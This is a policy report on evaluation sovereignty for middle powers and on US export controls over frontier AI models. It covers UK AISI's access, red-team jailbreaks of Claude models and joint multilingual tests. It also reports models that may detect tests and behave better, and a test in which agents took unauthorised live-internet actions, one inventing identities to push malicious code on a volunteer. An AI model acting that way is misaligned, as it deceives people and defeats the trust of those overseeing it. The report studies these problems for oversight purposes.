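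Under a separate exemption, a developer need not meet the Code's standards for protecting a model from theft if at least one downloadable model is more capable. This makes sense when thieves could download something better. But the Code does not explain how to assess a model that is weaker overall than a downloadable one but stronger in one dangerous field, such as virology.

Finally, the reference model may turn out to be less safe than everyone thought. A company that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. That is about as long as the lag between leaders and followers, and the company can keep selling its new model in the meantime. If it has published the weights, the late assessment may reveal a danger when the company can no longer withdraw the model.

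## Can a country test models it did not build?

A government that does not want to rely on a developer's safety claims can test the model itself. Evaluation sovereignty, not yet a standard term, is a country's ability to test AI systems and reach its own judgement of their safety. Officials and companies more often talk about "AI sovereignty", which Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes as a central but ambiguous term. The products sold under that name mostly concern chips, data and local hosting. A country can have all of these and still lack staff who can judge whether a model is safe. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that dependent states need the capacity to evaluate, contain and operate foreign models more than the capacity to train their own.

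Evaluation sovereignty combines four abilities, and a country may have some without the others. Its government needs the compute, software and staff to run tests, which involves giving a model many tasks and scoring the results. It also has to be able to design tests, deciding what counts as harm and what score should cause concern. It needs access to the model that is early and deep enough for the question it is asking. Finally, it has to be able to act on the results, for example by getting the developer to fix a fault or by keeping the model out of public services.

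*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for compute or access to models were at most partly independent. This is partly by definition, because the paper counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Hardware was not always the obstacle. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan speech recognition group, ran one study in about 20 hours of chip time, though tests of frontier models usually need far more.

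### What different levels of access reveal

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by how far a tester can see into the model, how much the developer explains and how long the tester has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats a company's internal records as a separate kind of access, since a tester could have the records without the model or the model without the records. Taken together, they suggest this comparison:

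| Access | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats ordinary users | What the model could do without safeguards, or any danger before release |
| Early access | Jailbreaks and dangerous skills that the developer can still address | Most rare behaviour and hidden triggers |
| Version without safeguards | How much the model could help an attacker who got past the safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to get past |
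| Internal records | What the model learned from, and what the developer's own tests found | Problems that the developer never looked for or wrote down |
| Full weights | The model's internal workings, and how further training changes it | How the developer trained the model, and safeguards that run outside it |

A tester who can only send questions and read answers will probably miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. A tester who makes 1,000 requests has a 9.5% chance of seeing it, but if the public makes a million requests, about 100 will get a dangerous answer. Some developers let testers see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. The tester can then estimate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear.

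Testers with full access to a model's internal workings can do much more. They can look for patterns that accompany lying, or train the model further to bring out abilities it normally hides. Developers worry that testers could leak this information or use it to reconstruct the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could reduce this risk by letting testers work through a controlled interface or on the company's premises. Developers still rarely give outsiders this access or their internal records. When METR tested a model for OpenAI, the company confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own results, but such a confirmation gives outsiders little to check.

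Open-weight models are the exception, since any country with suitable hardware can test them without permission. It can examine GLM-5.2 more deeply than most outside testers can examine Claude, and it can repeat the test years later on exactly the same model. But it can start only after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

Time matters as much as depth. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) sets out plans for a light, automated check taking one to two weeks, including the report, and a thorough examination by experts taking several weeks. With less than a week, testers can do little more than run tests they have already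 built.

### The UK AI Security Institute

No other middle power has a tester comparable to UK AISI, which the British government founded in November 2023. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, an annual budget of £66 million and priority access to computing resources. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

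According to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that let it test models before release. It has evaluated more than 30 models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all.

These agreements are voluntary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model without new legislation. UK AISI also cannot stop a release. It can design and run tests as well as almost anyone, but it depends on others to give it access to models and to act on the results.

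#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and judged it too dangerous for general release. UK AISI was the only non-American body that could test the model, and published its results within a week.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. A real attacker has to combine many of the skills that these challenges test separately, so UK AISI also built simulated networks, or cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

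Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. UK AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens. The model was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money could probably have got further. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part, so the test did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

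The ranges were easier than many real targets. They had no staff or software actively defending them, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had got inside, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The success rate is also uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

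Some people doubted that the model was as exceptional as Anthropic suggested. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, they pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on several cyber benchmarks and was released without catastrophe. UK AISI's test cannot settle that argument, because it measured what the model could do when told to attack. The number of real attacks also depends on who has access, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

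#### Claude Fable 5

In June UK AISI tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (staff who attack models to find weaknesses), described the result on 9 June. The team had a working jailbreak within a few hours of getting access, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). At first it worked only for single questions, but after two more days the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task with software tools. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any dangerous request, so the team had not yet found one.

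The speed was not unusual. CNAS (2026) notes that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours that April. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI's red-team lead says that safeguards have improved where companies have invested in them, for example by adding separate classifiers, but not simply because models have become more capable. Every safeguard the team has tested can still be broken, though the difficulty varies by subject and developer. From the number of hours a jailbreak takes, a government mostly learns how much expert effort is needed to break the safeguards. A typical criminal would need longer than UK AISI's unusually skilled team, unless someone had already published the method.

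Anthropic disclosed the jailbreak in Fable 5's model card, which describes the model and its tests, and still released the model. A few days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. UK AISI's finding may not have prompted the order, since the Wall Street Journal reported that a separate jailbreak by Amazon had alarmed officials. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that GPT-5.5 had it too. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Only the United States had the power to take the model off the market, although Britain had helped expose the weakness of its safeguards.

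#### Seventeen days without early access

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give these models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies". According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the US government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

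The government dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that UK AISI can no longer take early access for granted. The American argument has some merit, because each additional tester of an unreleased model with strong hacking skills is another possible source of leaks. But a 17-day interruption can be long enough to prevent testing before release. The models were already public when news of the request broke, so UK AISI had lost its chance to find faults in them beforehand.

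### Legal powers and smaller institutes

The EU AI Office has the powers that UK AISI lacks. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

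The EU's technical capacity is less developed. Schwab and colleagues report that the Commission has promised to fund a European evaluation capacity by 2027, including for cybersecurity. Until then, the Office will probably depend heavily on developers' own reports and on outside experts. Its powers mainly cover models on the European market, so they are of little use for models that a company keeps internal or that the American government bars from export.

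Most other middle powers are building the capacity to test models before they require developers to submit to tests. Canada plans to expand its institute. Singapore has proposed a basic set of required safety tests and, eventually, a system for accrediting testers. Schwab and colleagues find that neither creates a duty for developers. Without such a duty, a small institute has less to bargain with than UK AISI, because developers gain less from its expertise and approval.

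### Joint tests and languages

Smaller institutes can share the work. In 2024, ten of them, including those of Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada, founded an international network that has published three joint tests. The first was a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025 the members tested models in ten languages and on cybersecurity tasks, and in July 2025 they tested AI agents.

Adan and colleagues categorised what each institute did in these tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. In the language test, for example, Singapore ran everything on its own platform and wrote the instructions for the people who judged the answers. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, Korea and the EU AI Office ran their own in the test of agents. There is no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of the three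 tests.

Canada's case suggests that money is not the only explanation. Canada translated test questions, judged answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Kenya did similar work in Kiswahili, and for the agent test it also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them by its own rules. The records do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. Taking part in a joint test did not show that either country could repeat it alone.

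The tests found differences between languages. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a warning but still gave part of the harmful instructions. A tester working only in English would not have found this, and a filter that looks for a warning might count such an answer as a refusal.

In the test of agents, another AI model judged many of the answers, and its judgements were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India was not a member of the network, so no Indian institute helped judge the Telugu and Hindi answers. An unreliable judge can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and only someone who reads the language will notice. Adan and colleagues cannot show that the division of work caused these errors, but they point out that the people best placed to detect them had the least control over the testing tools. They recommend that every participant get direct access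 to the models and lead at least one part of the test.

A country whose language is missing from the leading institutes' tests has a strong reason to have some testers of its own. It needs them less for dangers common to all countries, such as attacks on software, because the results from London should mostly apply there too.

### Results that mislead or expire

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would otherwise. Apollo Research raised this concern after Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed little deception in Apollo's tests. A tester who sees only the final answers cannot easily tell whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test. The model's written reasoning helps, though it may omit some of what influences the model. The developer's own test transcripts also help, because they show how the model behaved in other settings.

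The attack on real targets during a UK AISI test in July 2026 raised the opposite problem, because the model may have mistaken real people for part of an exercise. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute set seven models a hacking challenge over 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real.

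UK AISI noticed the incident only because its security team spotted unusual traffic leaving a test machine. It was not monitoring the agents as they worked, and it had not reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable. It has since promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. A country that wants to test dangerous models without their safeguards therefore has to pay for containment as well as testers. An institute with only a handful of engineers would be more likely to miss such an incident or notice it late.

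Even accurate results go out of date quickly. A month after the first Mythos evaluation, UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that cyber capability was doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that UK AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and that newer models have since exceeded this rate. A doubling time of 4.7 months means roughly a sixfold increase in a year, so a government that relies on a single test for a year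 will have a badly outdated picture of the threat. UK AISI also argued in 2024 that the science was too young to certify any system as safe.

Frequent testing requires people who are hard to hire, because someone who can break a frontier model's safeguards in a few hours can also work for its developer, probably at several times the salary. UK AISI pays less than private companies but still recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, helped by early political support and the many AI researchers already in London. Few other capitals have as many researchers to hire from.

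### One trusted tester or many?

Published budgets give a rough idea of what duplication would cost. UK AISI spends £66 million a year. Canada's government launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about £5 million a year. Suppose each of ten countries wants a British-sized programme for the dangers that all of them share and a Canadian-sized one for its own languages and public services. Working separately, they would pay

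10 × (£66m + £5m) = £710 million a year.

If they shared the large programme and kept only the small ones separate, they would pay

£66m + 10 × £5m = £116 million a year,

or less than £12 million each. The saving is uncertain, since UK AISI's budget also covers research that is not testing, and an institute with ten governments in charge would need more staff and more meetings. But money is probably the smaller problem. Ten institutes of that size would need about 1,000 technical staff, and it is doubtful that enough qualified people exist outside the leading companies.

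Developers would find it easier to deal with one tester. CEPA warns that companies could face overlapping tests with conflicting standards. Pooling would also reduce the risk of leaks. If each institute with early access had a 1% chance per year of leaking something important, ten institutes would have nearly a 10% chance per year of at least one leak. A developer that fears leaks may give all ten shallower access than it would have given one.

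But a single tester is easy to block. The White House interrupted Britain's early access with one request, and any country relying on British results would have lost them too. A request covering ten governments, some of them important customers, would at least have been more awkward to make. A single tester can also make mistakes that nobody corrects. More institutes would help with this only if they worked differently, and several already use Inspect, so an error in that software could affect them all.

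Countries can share testing staff more easily than they can reconcile their national interests. A government may need to test a model against secret information about its own power grid, which it will not give to a foreign institute. It may also suspect that the tester's government has something to gain from the result, as with CAISI's reports on Chinese models. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, doubts that any single outside tester could set standards for the world. China would probably not accept British findings about its own companies' models without a way to check them.

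A small institute can do some of that checking cheaply. It could use Inspect to repeat one of UK AISI's public tests on GLM-5.2 and compare the results. If they matched, it would have some reason to trust UK AISI's work on the closed models it cannot test itself. If the results differed, it could ask why before its government relied on either.

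## What happens if the leader's government cuts off access?

A country that has thoroughly tested a foreign model and built public services on it can still lose access overnight. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had to switch them off for customers everywhere. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

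### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic had restricted access before the government did. In April it judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and instead offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. On 2 June it announced wider access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. The same day, the White House published an executive order that asked developers to show their most capable models to the US government first.

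On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

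The government's request about OpenAI's next model was milder. The White House asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. It released the model publicly in July.

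Americans regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the controls, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the approved group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

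### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something it used to do freely. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

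Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had been used before to justify a ban on all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

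The letter did not mention hacking, but officials told Anthropic separately that they were worried about a jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had found it by getting Fable 5 to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and all of them could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If those tests were sound, the ban kept this particular capability from almost nobody, though Anthropic had an interest in that result. The government lifted the controls only after the company had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

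There may have been other motives for the letter. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the letter as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. A foreign government could do little about either cause, and its hospitals and banks would have lost Fable 5 over a dispute they had no part in.

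It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that foreign users could copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay finds this weak because, under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Congress is also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have that power yet.

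An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. Even a strong legal case is of little use to a follower when a ban can cause harm within days and a court may take months to rule.

### Foreign testers and defenders

The ban made no general exception for safety work. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and had come close to a universal jailbreak, but the ban treated its staff like any other foreign nationals. CAISI tested the new classifier while the models were offline. Other governments had to rely on CAISI's judgment that the safeguards were strong while they were in dispute.

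Defenders abroad also waited longer than American ones. Approved US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for Glasswing's international partners. Anthropic announced on 1 July that access was restored, but didn't say when each foreign partner got it back. UK AISI must have had Mythos 5 again in July, because the model was used in the test in which AI agents attacked real targets.

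A few days without access probably did little harm. A longer gap could be serious, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software helps whoever has it first. American organisations could repair their own systems while foreign ones did not know what to look for. The harm would be smaller if those with access promptly reported the flaws to the software's makers, who could then send repairs to users everywhere. A country that cannot get the model for its own defenders should at least ask for this reporting.

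### Access rules since the ban

The executive order of 2 June now matters more than the letter. Under the order, agencies use classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it, and the two then choose the first trusted partners together. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

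Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system and asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Washington's decision that month to stop holding models back from British testers helped Britain, but other countries still can't read the rule that applies to them.

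For now, foreigners can use the models that American companies release to the public, but the US government and its chosen partners get access first. In the announcement that restored Fable 5, Anthropic promised American agencies earlier access to its models, staff to help with tests and a large amount of compute. It made no similar promise to other countries' agencies.

### Guarantees of access

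A government that cannot build a frontier model might try to secure access to one by treaty or contract. In *Import Imperatives*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that most middle powers should do this. He considers ordinary subscriptions too unreliable because young companies keep changing their prices and products. He wants governments to sign framework agreements with several developers. The agreements would supply the state directly and set conditions for private firms' contracts.

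Leicht distinguishes three dangers and warns against adopting an expensive remedy for a minor danger. The last column compares his remedies with what happened in June.

| Danger | Leicht's remedy | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or offers a worse model | Software that can switch between suppliers | High: users could move to Opus 4.8 or another company's model |
| The supplier rations computing capacity | Data centres in several countries, including some at home | Low: the ban followed the user's nationality, wherever the servers were |
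| The supplier or its government ends access | Secure domestic facilities for the most sensitive uses, and a weaker developer in an allied country | Moderate: essential work could continue on a less capable model |

Using two American suppliers gives a buyer less protection than it seems to. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of an interruption in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both are interrupted in the same year is 1%. If half the risk comes from government orders that affect both, that chance rises to about 5%. In late June, Fable 5 was offline and GPT-5.6 was open only to approved partners, so a foreign buyer with contracts at both companies could use neither company's newest model.

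Leicht calls a complete cut-off a nuclear option that would ruin the exporter's reputation and the exporting companies' business for a long time. That may be true of a permanent cut-off, but the harm from a brief one is evidently small enough for a government to risk. The June ban was short and hurt Anthropic's American customers as much as its foreign ones, and less than three months later the White House was again asking companies to withhold models, this time from British testers.

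A company's promise cannot override an order from its own government. In 2025 Microsoft told Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there, which is about as much as a company can offer. Allies therefore need a commitment from the US government. Congress can cut off even a close ally, as it did in 1946 when it passed a law that excluded Britain from American nuclear research. Leicht thinks a technology deal between Britain and the United States came closest to his proposal, but that deal has stalled.

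A guarantee is more believable when breaking it would be slow, visible or expensive. If the criteria for a cut-off are secret, nobody abroad can tell whether the exporter has kept its word. An agreement could instead name the dangers that justify a cut-off and require written reasons. It could also set a notice period of, say, 60 days, during which existing users keep the model they already have. Ninety minutes was too short even for Anthropic to identify its foreign users. In 60 days, a health service could test another model before switching to it.

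Safety testers need a separate clause. The exemption of 26 June shows that the Commerce Department can write a licence for named organisations and their foreign staff within two weeks, so it could write one for UK AISI or its counterparts in advance. This would have little downside for the United States, because a test institute has only a few dozen users and the developer can check them by name.

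A copy of the weights in a guarded data centre on the buyer's territory would protect the buyer better than any written agreement. Washington might order people not to use it, but nobody in America could switch it off. The buyer would still need American consent before the weights arrived, and export law applies most clearly to weights. Developers would also worry about theft. Leicht suggests such facilities only for national security work, and even there a leader will probably agree only if the buyer has something it wants. Countries with a strong position in the supply chain have more to offer.

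### A reserve of open-weight models

A downloaded open-weight model keeps working even if its developer's government cuts off access. A country can store several of the best ones and keep enough chips at home to run them for hospitals, payment systems and network defence. It would normally use better foreign models and switch to the stored ones only if it lost access.

An up-to-date reserve starts about seven months behind the frontier, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If the supply of new open models stopped at the cut-off, the gap would grow to about 22 points after a year at the current speed of progress. That might hardly matter for routine office work, but it could matter a great deal for defence against attackers who use newer models.

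The supply of open models is not secure either. Leicht doubts that companies will keep giving away models that cost so much to train, or that China will remain generous once other countries depend on it. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Of these, 23 relate to AI, including large language models and AI agents. Days later a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration they need to release models openly and license them abroad. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account's assurance that AI companies can carry on with business "as usual".

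The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American letter. The letter stopped people from using models on Anthropic's servers. The draft would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps but would control the transfer of the technology itself, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A country that relies on American services and Chinese downloads could therefore lose both. It can partly protect itself by downloading each good open model when it comes out, since no later rule can remove a stored copy. It should also check each model's licence, since some restrict how the model can be used. Meta's Llama licence, for example, forbids most military uses.

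Domestic compute mostly means American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, says chips are more likely to be diverted there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian one can, which is a problem for a government that wants compute outside American control. However, chips that are already installed keep running after an export ban, so a country can build up a stock of them, which it cannot do with subscriptions.

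The reserve also carries safety risks, because the country has to supply its own classifiers and monitoring for models that have mostly proved easier to misuse than the leading closed ones. A ministry that switches overnight in an emergency will be running an unfamiliar model with access to its files, perhaps with instructions written for a different one. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which of their systems call a restricted model, directly or through a supplier, and to review any replacement before sending work to it. A government can do both before it loses access, and can run its critical services on the reserve for a day or two each year to find out what fails.

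No country could afford to run its whole economy this way. Leicht compares it to living on wartime infrastructure in peacetime, which would bankrupt a country before war began. A reserve of models that covers only critical services is far cheaper, and the country can test those few models properly.

### National models in India and the United Arab Emirates

The June ban gave many governments a stronger reason to build national models. RUSI lists regional models from Latin America to Southeast Asia, as well as a British consortium that includes the arms maker BAE Systems and plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) started earlier, so their results are more informative than the newer plans.

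In September 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then the largest model anyone could download and among the best. The institute trained it on Amazon's cloud, with up to 4,096 chips. The UAE did not keep that position. Two years later a university in Abu Dhabi presented K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The UAE has also agreed to host a very large data centre for OpenAI, and the data centre needs American chips and licences. Money and political will were enough for the UAE to reach the front rank of open models once, but to stay there it would have had to raise its spending as fast as the leaders did.

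India chose the start-up Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a national language model and gave it subsidised access to about 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 0.4% of the American computing power counted that October. Sarvam's first large release after the award was an adaptation of a model from the French company Mistral. In February 2026 it presented a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch. India gained engineers who have trained a large model, and systems that handle Indian languages well. They are useful in a cut-off and for testing foreign models, but they do not replace Fable 5.

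Leicht worries more about how national champions affect governments than about their cost. A minister who has put a few hundred million into a local developer will be tempted to wait another year before admitting that it is not catching up, and to make public bodies use its products in the meantime. He recommends limited support that does not discriminate against imports. He would also let several European allies share one weaker developer, such as Mistral, as a fallback.

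### A joint frontier project

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and its lead drafter works at an Oxford research programme on AI governance. The paper argues that countries without a frontier model must either depend on foreign systems or be weaker without them. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries can share the expense.

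The project would have a few central sites, so not every member would host one. Countries would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the models in proportion, somewhat as they do at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Appointed managers would run the project without seeking consensus on every decision. Abecassis and colleagues count on Europe's public computing plans, including five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have spent decades in California, and citation counts are a poor guide to who can manage a large training run today.

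Cost is the largest obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. They assume that costs will keep growing at past rates, 2.4 times a year for training and 1.9 times for clusters. The projections exclude researchers' salaries and cover only one run and one cluster, while a leading company pays for many experiments and often several clusters. The projections may also be too low. Anthropic's chief executive expected single runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times the projection for that year. Stargate, the data centre programme that OpenAI announced in January 2025, was to cost $500 billion over four years. The European commitments that Abecassis and colleagues cite total a little over €20 billion, less than a twentieth of Stargate's planned cost.

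The problem gets worse with time. If the project took three years to build a cluster as good as today's best, the leader's newest cluster would by then cost almost seven times as much, at the *Blueprint*'s own growth rate of 1.9 times a year (1.9³ ≈ 6.9). Leicht makes the same objection more generally, noting that the most ambitious middle-power plans promise only to match the capacity America had a year earlier.

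Abecassis and colleagues accept that their project could not match American spending soon, so they would bet on better methods. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came close to the frontier for less money. Leicht replies that the search for new methods also benefits from scale, and that the leading companies have found several. DeepSeek is also an uncertain precedent, because Chinese developers seem to have learned a good deal from American models' answers. A project meant to protect its members from a cut-off could not count on having those answers.

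The project would not escape American export controls either. Its chips would come mostly from American companies, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note. A ban on new chips would do harm more slowly than the June ban did, because installed chips would keep working, but the project would stop growing while its rivals kept expanding.

### Another careful developer or another racer?

Abecassis and colleagues expect the project to make AI safer. They think the market undersupplies the reliability that banks and hospitals want. The project would not need quick profits and could concentrate on reliability. Researchers who distrust the large companies might join the project, and those companies might then have to become more responsible to keep their staff.

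The race models suggest that a successful project could make the race less safe, because it would add another close rival to the leaders. The cautious public developer that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had in mind could still make the race safer, but it would have to stay cautious even when that meant falling behind.

The *Blueprint* itself gives grounds for doubting this. It warns that the window is closing, that latecomers risk lasting weakness, and that only frontier-level models would reduce its members' exposure. Managers told this would find it hard to delay a model for six months because of a bad test result. Anthropic also began as a company for careful people, and it has since dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally.

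Abecassis and colleagues note that under shared control, members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold a model from the world. That would reassure a country afraid of another June 2026, but the same disagreement could prevent the members from holding back a model that was too dangerous to release.

Before spending anything, the founders could write down which test results would stop a training run, and give an outside institute the power to declare that the limit had been reached. They could also aim lower, at a shared model about six months behind the frontier that members keep for emergencies and safety research. This would cost much less and would not alarm the leaders. But members would still have to import the best systems, and a government that won't accept this dependence will want the larger project regardless of its effect on the race.

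## How did earlier followers cope with depending on a leader?

Britain lost access to American nuclear research in 1946 and regained much of it twelve years later, after building its own bombs. European aviation regulators always had access to American aircraft, but found in 2019 that they had trusted American safety checks too much. Medicines regulators depend on each other's work every day and have written rules for doing so.

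### Britain's nuclear programme

In 1941 the British government became the first to decide to build an atomic bomb, and President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British were unenthusiastic because they thought they were ahead in the science. A year later the American project had overtaken theirs, and Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge warned that Britain's research was "a dwindling asset". The two countries agreed to pool their work in August 1943, with Britain as the junior partner.

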